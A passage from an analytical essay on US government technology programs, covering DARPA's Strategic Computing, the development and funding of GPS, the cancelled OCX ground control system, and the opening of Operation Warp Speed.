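DARPA had also hoped for a general-purpose expert system that all three demonstrations could use. It paid two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop the technology, but Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, ended their contracts. The demonstrations instead used software written for each task. Squires increasingly treated a computing speed of a trillion operations a second as a goal in itself, and DARPA moved its effort to a new program called high performance computing. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, and Roland and Shiman write that only the accountants noticed. Congress never asked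 for a full review of what the spending had produced.

### Managers, milestones or immature science

Roland and Shiman found many faults with the program's management. They counted at least eight attempts to impose a scheme on the program, none of which lasted. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had joined DARPA to carry out the plan, all left within months of one another in 1985. The agency had seven directors during the program, including an acting one. Kahn's successor, Saul Amarel, spent much of his time dealing with budget cuts in 1986 and 1987.

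The program also had no effective systems integrator. As the Good Science Project explains, the people running the Pilot's Associate had no authority over the DARPA managers who funded the computers and speech research it needed. The Polaris office, by contrast, had directed the technical work on the whole weapon.

Cooper's timetable made this worse. Because he had sold the program on its demonstrations, work on them had to begin at about the same time as the research they depended on, so contractors had to plan around components that did not yet exist. A program can still succeed when its plan was designed to impress Congress. Roland and Shiman compare Strategic Computing with Polaris, which also had an elaborate plan that helped sell the program but bore little resemblance to the daily work.

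Results differed widely between fields under the same management, which is the best evidence for blaming the science. Speech recognition met or exceeded the ambitious goals of 1983, and by 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 1,000 words in real time with more than 90% accuracy. Vision and general-purpose expert systems were the greatest disappointments. Computers became much faster, but expert systems did not improve to match, because nobody had found a practical way to write and organise the large sets of rules they needed. Many AI problems also had to be solved step by step and gained little from the parallel machines that Squires favoured.

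*ARPA and SCI* concludes that the managers had little to do with the failures and criticises Roland and Shiman for spending so much time on the managers. Roland and Shiman's own view is close to this. They conclude that a project like the Apollo spacecraft can be planned as a whole when its components are available or within reach, but that Strategic Computing depended on components nobody had invented, and they found it hard to see how the program could have succeeded.

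The most convincing explanation for the failure to reach machine intelligence is that the science was immature, but the managers were partly responsible because they chose the goal and promised the dates. Better coordination might have produced a working Pilot's Associate, and an earlier review might have moved money out of general-purpose expert systems sooner, but neither would have given the Army's vehicle reliable computer vision.

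### What the money bought

The best defence of the program is its work on parallel computing. Squires supported Intel's Touchstone project and the Connection Machine, built by a new company, Thinking Machines, when many people doubted that computers with thousands of processors had a future. The machines worked, and other researchers took up the approach, but the machines were very hard to program, as ILLIAC IV had been. In May 1993 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported that DARPA had overemphasised hardware while the software was still too primitive, and had made no major purchases from rivals of its two favoured suppliers. Squires lost his post that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

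The program also trained people. It supported MOSIS, a service that saved money by combining many researchers' chip designs into one production run. A student could send in a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year. But Kahn had started funding it before Strategic Computing, so only part of the credit belongs to the program.

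The link to today's driverless cars is less direct. *ARPA and SCI* suggests that the vehicles of the 1980s may have encouraged DARPA to hold the Grand Challenge, a later competition for driverless vehicles. It says the company Waymo would probably not exist without that competition.

The boldest claim is about DART, a logistics planning program the US military used in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. *ARPA and SCI* cites a stronger one from Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, who said that DART had within months repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. DART was clearly useful, but Reis had an interest in estimating its value generously.

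Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing spent huge sums on AI, and wonders what would have happened if the program had backed networking. DARPA had largely left networking out, even though Kahn was an expert on it. The comparison depends on hindsight, and the Web needed the Internet, which DARPA had already helped to pay for.

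### The contrast with ARPANET

ILLIAC IV is the closer comparison, because it began within about a year of ARPANET, in the same office with some of the same people in charge. Both projects had quick approval, a capable technical leader and a contractor chosen by competition, so these cannot fully explain why ARPANET did better. The engineering task was different. ARPANET connected existing computers, using switching machines based on a commercial minicomputer, and it could start with four sites and grow, while ILLIAC IV needed several untried components before it could run at all.

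Strategic Computing differed from ARPANET in several ways at once. ARPANET started with $1 million, little outside scrutiny and a fairly narrow technical task. Strategic Computing had a thousand times as much money, a timetable, three military customers and the goal of machine intelligence. A less ambitious goal would not have needed such a large program, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of size and oversight from those of ambition. ILLIAC IV also missed its targets, under the light supervision of the 1960s. By 1983 DARPA had changed too, after a decade of pressure to show that its research had military uses.

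Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail. If that is even roughly right, ARPANET's success needs more explaining than the other two programs' disappointments. People also tend to judge ARPANET by what grew out of it and Strategic Computing by what its managers promised. Both fell short of their written goals, and ARPANET never made it routine to share programs and machines. Judged by what followed, Strategic Computing looks better than its reputation, but ARPANET still achieved far more for much less money.

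## GPS: a program its own service did not want

GPS had neither ARPANET's quick approval nor Polaris's emergency priority. The Air Force ran the program but tried several times to stop funding it, and officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense kept it going. Much of the inside account comes from Bradford Parkinson, the program's first director, but readers can check a good deal of it against General Accounting Office (GAO) audit reports, which began in 1977, and RAND's 1995 review of the program's history and costs.

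### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts a coded signal, along with the time and its position. *The Global Positioning System*, RAND's study for the White House (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), explains that the receiver generates the same code and shifts it until it matches the satellite's. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time, and multiplying that time by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite.

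Three distances would fix a position in three dimensions if the receiver had a perfect clock. But most receivers have a cheap one, and light travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even a tiny clock error spoils every measurement. Engineers call the uncorrected distance a pseudorange. Leaving out smaller errors, the pseudorange *p* to one satellite is:

*p* = √[(*X* − *x*)² + (*Y* − *y*)² + (*Z* − *z*)²] + *cb*

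Here *X*, *Y* and *Z* are the satellite's coordinates, which it broadcasts, and *x*, *y* and *z* are the receiver's. The square root is the true distance between them, *c* is the speed of light, and *b* is how far the receiver's clock is ahead of the satellites' clocks. The receiver must solve for *x*, *y*, *z* and *b*, so it needs four equations, one from each of four satellites.

A simpler case shows how an extra measurement can correct a bad clock. Suppose a ship lies on a straight line between two transmitters 1,000 km apart and measures its distances from them as 403 km and 603 km. The total is 6 km too long. The clock error adds the same amount to both measurements, so each must be 3 km too long. The ship is therefore 400 km from one transmitter and 600 km from the other, and its clock is ten millionths of a second fast.

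This method works only if the satellites' clocks are extremely accurate. An error of ten billionths of a second puts the distance out by 3 metres. Ground stations send corrections about once a day, so to stay within 3 metres a satellite's clock can drift by only about one part in nine trillion. In 1969 the Navy flew a quartz clock that it hoped would be stable to about one part in 100 billion, but even that much drift would put the distance out by about 260 metres after a day. GPS therefore needed atomic clocks that could survive for years in space, and nobody had yet built one.

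The signal mattered just as much. GPS uses code-division multiple access (CDMA), in which every satellite transmits on the same frequency but with its own code, so the receiver can tell the signals apart. In 1967 Robert Gold, a mathematician at the electronics firm Magnavox, worked out how to choose codes that a receiver would not confuse. The main alternative, side-tone ranging, measured distance with steady tones. *The Origins of GPS, Fighting to Survive* (Parkinson and Powers, 2010) argues that satellites using side-tone ranging on one frequency would have interfered with one another, and that using many frequencies would have made receivers complicated and expensive. CDMA also suited digital processing, so receivers became smaller and cheaper as chips improved.

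### Rival projects and a holiday weekend

The Navy's Transit satellites were in service by 1964, but they gave a position only every few hours and in two dimensions. A receiver needed 10 to 16 minutes of signal to calculate its position, and any error in its estimated speed made the result less accurate. The system was adequate for submarines but not for aircraft.

Two more ambitious projects were under way by 1964. At the Naval Research Laboratory, Roger Easton led Timation, which tested clocks in orbit and proposed 27 satellites at medium altitude. The Air Force and the Aerospace Corporation worked on a project later named 621B, which proposed clusters of higher satellites, with each cluster serving one region. A single cluster of four would have been enough to test the idea. In 1971 and 1972 the Air Force tested the 621B signal in the New Mexico desert, using transmitters on the ground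 and on a balloon in place of satellites, and located aircraft to within about 5 metres.

The Army also had a system, and the designers of Transit wanted to improve theirs. A committee of the three services, formed in 1968, spent years arguing about orbits, signals and the number of satellites. In April 1973 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the services to combine their work under Air Force leadership.

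That spring Parkinson gained the program's most important supporter by luck. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's new head of research and third-ranking official, was moving his family from Los Angeles and wanted official reasons to fly there at weekends. Parkinson and colleagues recall that the local commander ran out of subjects for Currie's Friday briefings and sent him to spend an afternoon with Parkinson, then a newly promoted colonel. But in August a review council under Currie rejected Parkinson's plan, which was essentially 621B, and Currie told Parkinson to return with one that used the best ideas of every service.

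Parkinson gathered about a dozen people at the Pentagon over the Labor Day weekend. They kept the Air Force's signal and its method of measuring distances to four satellites at once. They added atomic clocks, orbits much like those of Timation, and Transit's techniques for predicting where the satellites would be. Everyone there was an Air Force officer or an Aerospace engineer, so the Navy's ideas entered the joint design with nobody from the Navy present. The Pentagon approved the plan that December with no major changes.

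GAO was less impressed by how the program had begun. Staats (1977), in *Comparison of the NAVSTAR Program with the Acquisition Plan*, compared the program with reforms that a government commission had recommended in 1972. The commission wanted the Pentagon to define a military need first and then let companies propose different ways to meet it. With GPS, the services had settled on satellites before they documented the need. In 1971 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called for accuracy of about 18 metres, but they based that figure on what 621B was expected to achieve rather than on what the forces required.

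GPS followed the rules of its time, and GAO did not claim that the Pentagon had chosen badly. Its history suggests that a good program can start from a technical opportunity. But because no commander had asked for GPS, hardly any were ready to defend its budget.

### The Joint Program Office

By January 1974 the Joint Program Office in Los Angeles had grown to about 30 officers, with about 25 Aerospace staff. The Navy, Army, Marine Corps and Defense Mapping Agency each sent a deputy, and Parkinson gave the deputies real responsibilities instead of using them only as liaisons. He recalled that when he brought them to an Air Force program review, the 200 or so Air Force officers there gasped.

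Parkinson also wanted the office to be its own systems integrator. His commander, General Kenneth Schultz, had expected him to hire a company for the job and almost fired him over it. Parkinson persuaded him by pointing out that the satellites, ground stations and receivers mostly connected through radio signals. If the office defined the signals, it could control how the parts fitted together. Rockwell built the satellites, while General Dynamics and Magnavox developed the ground stations and most of the receivers. The ground stations later became the program's weak point when their planned replacement, OCX, failed.

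A sign on the office wall gave the mission as dropping five bombs in the same hole and building a cheap navigation receiver. The office gave Rockwell a short list of requirements, including the signal, its power on the ground, the orbit and the satellite's maximum weight, and left the design to the company. Part of Rockwell's fee depended on how well the satellites performed in orbit. The office also saved millions of dollars by launching them on refurbished Atlas F rockets, which the Air Force had retired as nuclear missiles.

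Long-lived satellites were essential to keeping GPS affordable. A fleet of 24 needs eight replacements a year if each satellite lasts three years, but only two or three if each lasts ten. Parkinson and Powers report that the first ten satellites lasted 7.6 years on average, although RAND gives their design life as only three. Satellites in the Soviet rival, GLONASS, lasted two or three years at most, so that system needed constant launches.

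The office had committed to atomic clocks because the Navy's work looked promising, but it also paid Rockwell to develop a different type as a backup with Efratom, a small German firm. The Navy's clock was not ready for the first three satellites, and on the fourth it failed after 12 hours because of a power supply fault. Without the backup, the first satellites would have had no working clocks. The Navy's contractor soon fixed the fault, and its later clocks performed very well.

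Parkinson and Powers write that the office never changed its requirements and that this kept cost increases small. This may be true of the basic satellite specification, but not of the program as a whole. The office increased the number of test satellites from four to six, and from 1980 the satellites also carried sensors to detect nuclear explosions. GAO's *Status Of The NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* (1978) reported that technical problems had delayed the program by about a year and that its estimated cost had risen by about $672 million.

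### The struggle for money

Air Force leaders thought GPS took money away from aircraft and weapons. Parkinson made many trips to explain to operational commanders how it would improve bombing, and met "skepticism and deafness". He says the Air Force generally opposed putting the system into service even after successful tests in 1978–80. GAO's *NAVSTAR Should Improve the Effectiveness of Military Missions* (1980) supports his account of the tests, finding that GPS was significantly more accurate than any existing navigation system.

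The Air Force had some good reasons to resist GPS. Pace and colleagues point out that GPS supported all the services, and no single service wanted to pay most of the cost of something the others would use. Its value was also harder to see than that of a tank or an aircraft. GAO had similar doubts, finding in 1977 that the program had not established performance requirements for particular users. GAO later urged Congress to make the Pentagon name the weapons that would use GPS, and the older navigation systems it would replace, before paying for full-scale development.

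Currie's rank let him force the uniformed services to pay. One general was so angry about Parkinson's access to Currie that he berated Parkinson in a Pentagon corridor. The Pentagon also moved $66 million from the Navy to GPS. In 1974 the Transit program had asked for funds to upgrade its satellites to track test flights of the Navy's Trident missile. Parkinson and two colleagues proposed relaying GPS signals from the missile instead, and the Pentagon agreed after three briefings. The money paid for two extra satellites, which gave the program more testing time and some protection against a failed launch, since its original budget had included no spares.

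GAO's figures broadly confirm the transfer. Staats gives $71.9 million for the missile tests, which were part of a first phase whose expected cost had risen from $150 million to $288.3 million. The missile tests account for about half of that increase. The Army's and Navy's own contributions equal most of the rest, and the first estimate may have left them out.

Early cost estimates for the whole program left out the receivers needed to use the system and the replacement satellites needed to keep it running. The 1977 edition of GAO's *Status of the NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* warned that the full cost would be more than twice the official figure.

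| Date | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1977 | $1.2 billion | Development and the first full set of satellites |
| March 1977 | Over $3 billion | GAO's own forecast for the whole program |
| April 1978 | $3.7 billion | $1.5 billion for the system, $1.7 billion related to receivers, $0.5 billion for replacement satellites |
| 1995 | $8.3 billion | Spending since 1974, including launches and nuclear sensors |

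The last figure is from Pace and colleagues, who did not adjust it for inflation. It also covers more than the earlier figures, so the table does not measure overruns alone. But anyone who approved GPS based on the first figure was agreeing to much more spending than estimated.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense had protected the program, but in 1979 it cut $500 million, about 30%, from the program's budget for fiscal years 1981 to 1986. The planned fleet shrank from 24 satellites to 18 plus three spares. The program office reduced the satellites' weight, power and protection against attack, and dropped a plan to offer limited service in 1981.

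Between 1980 and 1982, the program lost all its funding in the budget process, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense had to restore it. Parkinson gives much of the credit to his former deputy, Steve Gilbert, who was by then working in that office, and believes GPS would almost certainly never have happened without him. RAND's study concludes only that the office's support seems to have contributed to the program's survival.

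The next delay came from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, not from the Air Force's attitude. The Pentagon had decided to launch its GPS satellites on the shuttle, and switching to Delta II rockets set the program back two years. In 1988 the Air Force reversed the cost-saving cut of 1979 and restored the plan for 24 satellites, including three spares, after finding that 18 did not perform well enough.

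The Gulf War of 1990–91 showed the value of GPS more convincingly than briefings had, even though only 16 satellites were working at the time. Troops used it to find their way across a desert with few roads or landmarks, and some taped receivers to vehicles and helicopter instrument panels. The system reached full operation in 1995, about eight years later than the Pentagon had planned in 1977.

### Who invented GPS

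Easton claimed that GPS and Timation were essentially the same system. In October 1970 he applied for a patent on a satellite navigation method, and he received it in January 1974, a few weeks after the Pentagon approved GPS. Parkinson and Powers reply that the patent described a different system, which used side-tone ranging, gave a position in only two dimensions and needed a very stable clock, typically atomic, in the user's equipment. They trace the four-satellite method to a 1966 Aerospace Corporation study by James Woodford and Hideyoshi Nakamura. The study remained secret until 1979, so few outsiders could have known of it when Easton applied for his patent.

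The strongest evidence for the Navy laboratory's contribution is GAO's 1977 report, which outsiders wrote long before supporters of Parkinson and Easton began arguing in print. In it, Staats traces the signal to 621B but the orbits to Timation, and credits the Navy with most of the work on space clocks. The orbits mattered because they let GPS cover the world without ground stations in foreign countries, which 621B would have needed. RAND's account divides the credit in much the same way, and adds that both projects had proposed atomic clocks but only the Navy had tested the idea.

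Parkinson is right that Easton's patent does not describe GPS. But he gives Timation too little credit when he treats the Air Force study as the blueprint, because his own team changed the Air Force plan in important ways after the council rejected it. His colleague Gaylord Green adjusted the Navy's orbits so that satellites passed over the same test range every day, but this was more a useful improvement on Timation's design than a separate invention. No single person invented GPS. The rivalry between the Air Force and the Navy delayed a decision for years, but it also gave the program two sets of tested ideas to combine.

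### Opening the signal to civilians

The GPS design included a civilian signal from 1973 onward. Parkinson told Congress about civilian uses when he testified on the new system, and GAO's *Should NAVSTAR Be Used for Civil Navigation?* (1979) confirms that until mid-1978 people widely assumed that civilians would have free access. A popular story instead says that President Reagan opened a secret military system to the public after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983, killing 269 people.

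The assumption came into doubt partly because tests showed the civilian signal was accurate to 20 to 30 metres, when engineers had expected about 100. The Pentagon worried that enemies would use it and developed selective availability, which made the civilian signal less accurate by adding errors to the satellites' clocks and reported positions. Reagan's announcement therefore committed the government to offering civilian aircraft a service whose future had become uncertain, though it did not create civilian GPS.

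Some civilian agencies were reluctant to use GPS. When Parkinson asked the Federal Aviation Administration to send a deputy to his office, a senior official there replied, "We don't want GPS, we don't need GPS". Surveyors became the first large group of commercial customers. The unfinished system was already useful to them because they could wait for enough satellites to pass overhead, and it cut the cost of some surveys by 80% to 90%. Their purchases helped American manufacturers pay for research on better receivers.

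The military soon needed those manufacturers. It had too few receivers of its own for the Gulf War, so it hurriedly bought more than 10,000 commercial ones, and nearly 90% of the receivers used in the war were commercial. The Pentagon had switched on selective availability in March 1990 but turned it off that August, because the errors would have misled its own troops. It turned selective availability back on in July 1991.

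By then, civilians were learning to remove the errors. In differential GPS, a receiver at a known location measures the error in the signals and broadcasts corrections to nearby receivers. The Coast Guard began building a differential GPS network to give ships accuracy of 10 metres or better, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another part was adding. President Clinton ended selective availability in May 2000.

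In September 1991, the government had also promised other countries free use of the civilian service for at least ten years from 1993. The promise gave companies and foreign governments more confidence to build equipment around an American military system.

RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, estimated in 2019 that GPS had brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in economic benefits since the 1980s. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on assumptions about what people would have used without GPS. The Pentagon had justified the program mainly as a way to make bombing more accurate and replace many separate military navigation systems, but much of the economic value came from uses such as timing for telephone networks, which rely on the satellites' clocks more than on location data. The government supplied the satellites and a free signal, and private companies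 found most of the uses.

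## OCX: the failed replacement for the GPS control system

The Pentagon began modernising GPS in 2000, five years after the system reached full operation. It planned new satellites and receivers, but neither could do everything it was designed for without new control software on the ground. In 2010 the Air Force hired Raytheon to build that software, the Next Generation Operational Control System, or OCX. The Pentagon cancelled OCX in April 2026 and kept the old control system. By then OCX was about ten years late and had cost about $6.27 billion.

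### What the ground segment does

The corrections that keep GPS accurate come from its ground segment. GAO's *GPS* (2015), the most detailed audit of OCX's early years, lists 17 monitoring stations around the world that track the signals. A master control station in Colorado, with an alternate in California, uses their data to work out the state of each satellite's clock and orbit, and four ground antennas send the corrections to the satellites. Apart from the antennas and stations, the ground segment is mostly software.

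The old software could not control the newest features of satellites already in orbit. The most important of these was M-code, an encrypted military signal that is harder to jam. According to GAO, the Air Force had launched the first satellite able to broadcast it in 2005. OCX was meant to control M-code, several new civilian signals and a new generation of satellites called GPS III. According to Breaking Defense (2016), the Air Force also expected OCX to double the accuracy of the signal and protect the system against attacks from outside and inside.

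### From the contract to the 2016 breach

From 2007 the Air Force paid Raytheon and Northrop Grumman about $160 million each to build competing prototypes, and in February 2010 it gave Raytheon an $886 million development contract. Raytheon was to deliver Block 1, which would operate the old and new satellites, in August 2015, and Block 2, with the full M-code signal, in March 2016.

The Air Force estimated that the whole program, including the prototypes and its own management costs, would cost $3.5 billion. The final cost was $6.27 billion, about 1.8 times as much, but the Air Force did not make a detailed estimate until 2012, when the work was already in trouble. The $886 million contract covered only part of the program, so comparing it with the final cost would exaggerate the overrun.

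By the end of 2014 the expected cost of Raytheon's contract had reached $1.98 billion. A year later General John Hyten, head of Air Force Space Command, called OCX "a disaster, just a disaster", Lincoln Daily News reported. On 30 June 2016 the Air Force declared a breach of the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress and reassess a program when its cost exceeds the approved baseline by more than 25%.

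Raytheon had lost $48.3 million in fees by then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Declares Nunn-McCurdy Breach on OCX*. This was less than 5% of the contract's $1.1 billion growth, which the government was paying for.

The Pentagon's acquisition chief, Frank Kendall, decided that October to continue OCX. Defence Industries' *Raytheon's OCX Offering Survives Nunn-McCurdy Breach* (2016) reports that he certified the program as essential to national security and found no acceptable alternative. Officials had considered cancelling it but judged this unworkable because another ground system would take too long to design and field, according to DoD News' *DoD Decision Breathes New Life Into Critical OCX Satellite Program*.

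The restructured program combined Blocks 1 and 2 into one delivery. The Department of Defense's *OCX December 2017 SAR* (2018), an official progress report, argued that this would be cheaper and would spare the operators a second changeover. Both were reasonable aims for a service in constant use, but combining the blocks meant that more of the new system had to work at once.

### Why the work went wrong

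GAO traced much of the trouble to the way the program began. The Air Force awarded the contract before a preliminary design review, which checks that a design is mature enough for detailed work. The Air Force thought the prototypes had reduced the risk, and it did not want to keep paying two companies. When the review took place in August 2011, Raytheon had designed only two of the eight planned rounds of software development. Raytheon later put off difficult work to the remaining rounds.

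The largest misunderstanding was about cybersecurity. Earlier military programs had routinely received waivers from some of the Pentagon's security rules, and Raytheon expected the same for OCX. The Air Force granted none, because GPS was so important and the threats were growing. Raytheon officials told GAO that they did not understand the full extent of the requirements until as late as 2013. The threats also changed while OCX was being developed. In Defense News' *Official Cyber Requirements Remain Complex for OCX* (2016), an official said that a requirement to detect and block intrusions might have meant four things eight years earlier but now meant 4,000.

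The Air Force made further changes of its own. It had only a preliminary specification for M-code in 2010, and it later revised the specifications for OCX's connections to other government systems. Raytheon estimated that nearly two-thirds of the requirements in place at the 2011 review had changed by mid-2012. In January 2012 the Air Force also told the company to bring forward the software, now called Block 0, for launching and testing GPS III satellites. Raytheon had to rework its plan two years into the job, and the satellites also turned out to be late.

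Raytheon's own work was poor too. Its teams used computers with different hardware, operating systems and settings, so software that ran on one often needed reworking for another. Government inspectors found that Raytheon's peer reviews of new code were inconsistent and missed many defects, which then appeared later, when they cost more to fix. Even after a pause in 2013 and 2014 to correct such problems, Raytheon still found defects faster than it could fix them.

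The Air Force kept giving its superiors optimistic forecasts, even though independent teams appointed by the Office of the Secretary of Defense had warned of longer delays. GAO's account allows a comparison of their dates for Block 1:

| Air Force forecast | Independent forecast |
|---|---|
| February–October 2016 (made July 2012) | November 2016–March 2017 (made October 2011) |
| December 2016 (made September 2013) | February–July 2018 (made March 2013) |
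| July 2019 (made December 2014) | November 2020 (made October 2014) |

The independent teams' forecasts were closer each time, though they also predicted delivery years too early. An official told GAO that the teams' findings were essentially advice, which the program manager did not have to follow.

Raytheon disputed parts of this account. Its officials told GAO that the Air Force had asked for the varied computer setups to save money on hardware, and that the contract did not specify how thoroughly the company had to check open-source software for security. Program officials agreed that some requirements had not been well understood at the start, which supports Raytheon's complaints about unclear requirements. According to Inside GNSS's *GAO Report*, the company also said in 2015 that reviewers had confirmed the program's "very solid systems engineering foundation", but the breach a year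 later makes that claim hard to accept.

Loren Thompson of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, put at least half the blame on the Air Force. He said in Defense Daily's *Critical GPS OCX Nunn-McCurdy Breach Was Predictable, Expert Says* that everyone on the Air Force's negotiating team had moved to other jobs soon after the 2010 award.

### Acceptance and cancellation

The delays continued after the restructuring. In 2019 GAO warned that the program might discover problems late and had no plan for an independent assessment of its full schedule. In *GPS Modernization* (2022), GAO expected the ground segment in 2023. Raytheon completed a qualification test in December 2023, but New Space Economy's summary of a 2024 GAO report put the backlog at nearly 300 critical deficiencies.

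The Space Force, which had taken over GPS from the Air Force, formally accepted OCX in July 2025, before the system was ready for use. According to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026), problems left over from factory testing still needed fixing, and nobody had yet shown that OCX could work with the rest of GPS. According to Defense Daily's *Upgrading Current GPS Ground System “Now a Viable Option”*, Thomas Ainsworth, the service's acting head of acquisition, described acceptance as the point at which testing passed from the contractor to the government.

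These tests used real satellites, antennas and receivers. They exposed problems across the system, and many were still unsolved when Ainsworth testified to Congress in March 2026, according to Vozpópuli. The commander of the unit that operates GPS said the faults would put existing military and civilian services at risk. On 17 April Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, cancelled the program. Four days later SpaceX launched the tenth and last GPS III satellite.

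RTX, Raytheon's parent company, disputes that it failed to deliver OCX. Before the cancellation, it told SpaceNews that the Space Force had accepted a "mission-capable system" and taken operational control in 2025 (*Pentagon weighing termination of Raytheon GPS ground control contract*). Afterwards, it told Breaking Defense that Raytheon had delivered OCX and continued to support it (*Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges*). RTX is right about the contract, since the government did sign for the system. But no independent test result supports the claim that OCX was ready to run GPS, and the Space Force's account of the tests contradicts it.

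### The old system that took over

The Pentagon could cancel OCX in 2026 because it now had an alternative, which it had lacked in 2016. The current control system, the Architecture Evolution Plan (AEP), replaced a mainframe-based system in 2007, according to Via Satellite (2026). As OCX fell behind schedule, the Air Force began adding to AEP as a stopgap.

The first major addition to AEP, GPS III Contingency Operations, let it control the new satellites, a job for which GAO still described OCX as necessary in 2015. GAO's *Global Positioning System* (2017) records the start of a second project, M-code Early Use, to provide a limited version of the military signal. That upgrade arrived in 2020, according to Vozpópuli. Each addition protected the Air Force against another OCX delay but also removed part of the reason for finishing OCX.

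Lockheed Martin, which maintains AEP, had received $199 million in new awards between the cancellation and October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX*. The awards pay for newer computer technology and for an upgrade to control GPS IIIF, the next generation of satellites. The Space Force plans to launch the first GPS IIIF satellite in 2028, and GAO said the ground controls must be available by early 2027 to support that date. In October the Space Force was still negotiating a formal schedule.

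AEP does not yet do everything that the Air Force wanted from OCX. Twenty-one satellites carry equipment for L5, a newer civilian signal, but the ground system cannot monitor that signal, and the recent contracts do not cover adding this ability. The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented* reports GAO's warning that cancelling OCX creates risks for launching, checking and operating new satellites.

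The Space Force now wants gradual improvement to be the norm. In November 2026 it asked companies about a contract that would combine maintenance with continuous development, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026). The Space Force plans to award the contract in mid-2028, for five years with an option for five more, and to divide the work into separate orders to limit risk.

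### OCX and the first GPS program

Parkinson's office in the 1970s largely kept to its short list of requirements for the satellites. The OCX office started with requirements that neither side fully understood and then changed many of them. Some changes were unavoidable, because a system built to the security rules of 2010 would have been open to the attacks of 2025. The 1970s program faced no comparable demand to update its security.

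Integration was also easier for the original GPS, because its parts connected mostly through radio signals that Parkinson's office itself defined. OCX had to exchange data with many existing government systems, and its hardest tests with real equipment came 15 years after the contract was awarded.

Parkinson also had a staff chosen for its technical expertise. On OCX, Raytheon officials said that neither the company nor the Air Force had experience of a program with such complex security needs. The government's independent teams identified the main software problems by October 2011, but they lacked the authority that Kraft and Tindall had used on Apollo to make MIT change course.

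The greatest difference was that the first GPS satellites had no users. By 2026 there were more than six billion GPS devices, according to Dyer's (2026) testimony to Congress, and a faulty control system could have disrupted many of them at once.

### A lost ability or a harder task

OCX can be read as evidence that the American state has lost an ability it had in the 1970s. Most of GAO's findings support at least the charge of bad management. The risk of disrupting a live service cannot excuse the early contract, the weak code reviews or the optimistic forecasts, because they all came years before anyone connected OCX to a working satellite.

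But the first GPS program had incomplete estimates and long delays, so it is a poor standard for managing cost and schedule. Trouble with large software projects was also not new, since MIT had fallen badly behind on the much smaller Apollo guidance software.

The other reading is that replacing a system that billions of people use is harder than building the first one. This explains the cancellation well, because faults that engineers might have tolerated in an experimental system were unacceptable in one that had to take over GPS without interrupting it. It explains the long delay before 2025 less well. It also seems incomplete, because the Air Force replaced the mainframe system with AEP in 2007 while GPS was in use, and then upgraded AEP for a decade.

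AEP also weakens the claim that the state has generally lost ability, because the Air Force managed both AEP and OCX. The AEP upgrades suggest that the Air Force chose an unnecessarily risky way to modernise, although they were smaller jobs than OCX and so do not prove that better managers could have completed it as planned. The Air Force could have added functions to the working system from the start, as it eventually did, though some of the security improvements might have been difficult to fit into old software. Judging whether the state has become worse at building technology would require evidence from many programs, especially since the GPS office of the 1970s never had to attempt anything like OCX.

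## Two later successes: Operation Warp Speed and NASA's commercial cargo program

While OCX was falling behind, two other federal programs delivered technology that the government badly needed. Operation Warp Speed backed six COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, and two of them had emergency authorisation by the end of the year. Between 2006 and 2013, NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) program helped two companies develop rockets and spacecraft to carry supplies to the International Space Station. Both programs are evidence that the government could still succeed in technology after the Cold War, although companies did most of the design.

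### Six vaccines on three technologies

The government announced Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense. Its goal, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), was to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive at the drug company GSK, led the scientific work, and General Gustave Perna of the Army ran operations. The Pulitzer Center reports that Slaoui's main question before he took the job was whether anyone would interfere.

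Officials looked for vaccines that had strong results from animal tests or early human trials and could enter a large trial between July and November 2020. The company also had to show that it could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The government chose six vaccines that used three technologies:

- Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, from Moderna and from Pfizer with BioNTech, carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce the coronavirus's spike protein. The immune system then learns to recognise it.
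- Viral-vector vaccines, from Janssen and AstraZeneca, carry the instructions inside a harmless version of a cold virus.
- Protein vaccines, from Novavax and from Sanofi with GSK, contain the spike protein itself.

Only the protein technology had been used in licensed vaccines, so choosing a single technology would have been risky. Suppose each vaccine had a 40% chance of success. If the six outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. If vaccines that shared a technology always succeeded or failed together, it would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Six vaccines using one technology would then have had only a 40% chance of producing any success.

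The Polaris and GPS offices had paid for backups of critical components, and Warp Speed applied the same idea to the whole product by funding several vaccines. Strategic Computing, by contrast, had taken the risk of depending on several advances arriving together.

### Making doses before the results

A vaccine company normally waits for the results of one trial before paying for the next, because the later stages cost the most. Under Warp Speed, companies combined or overlapped some stages and began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. The government took on much of the financial risk of making doses that would be worthless if the vaccine failed.

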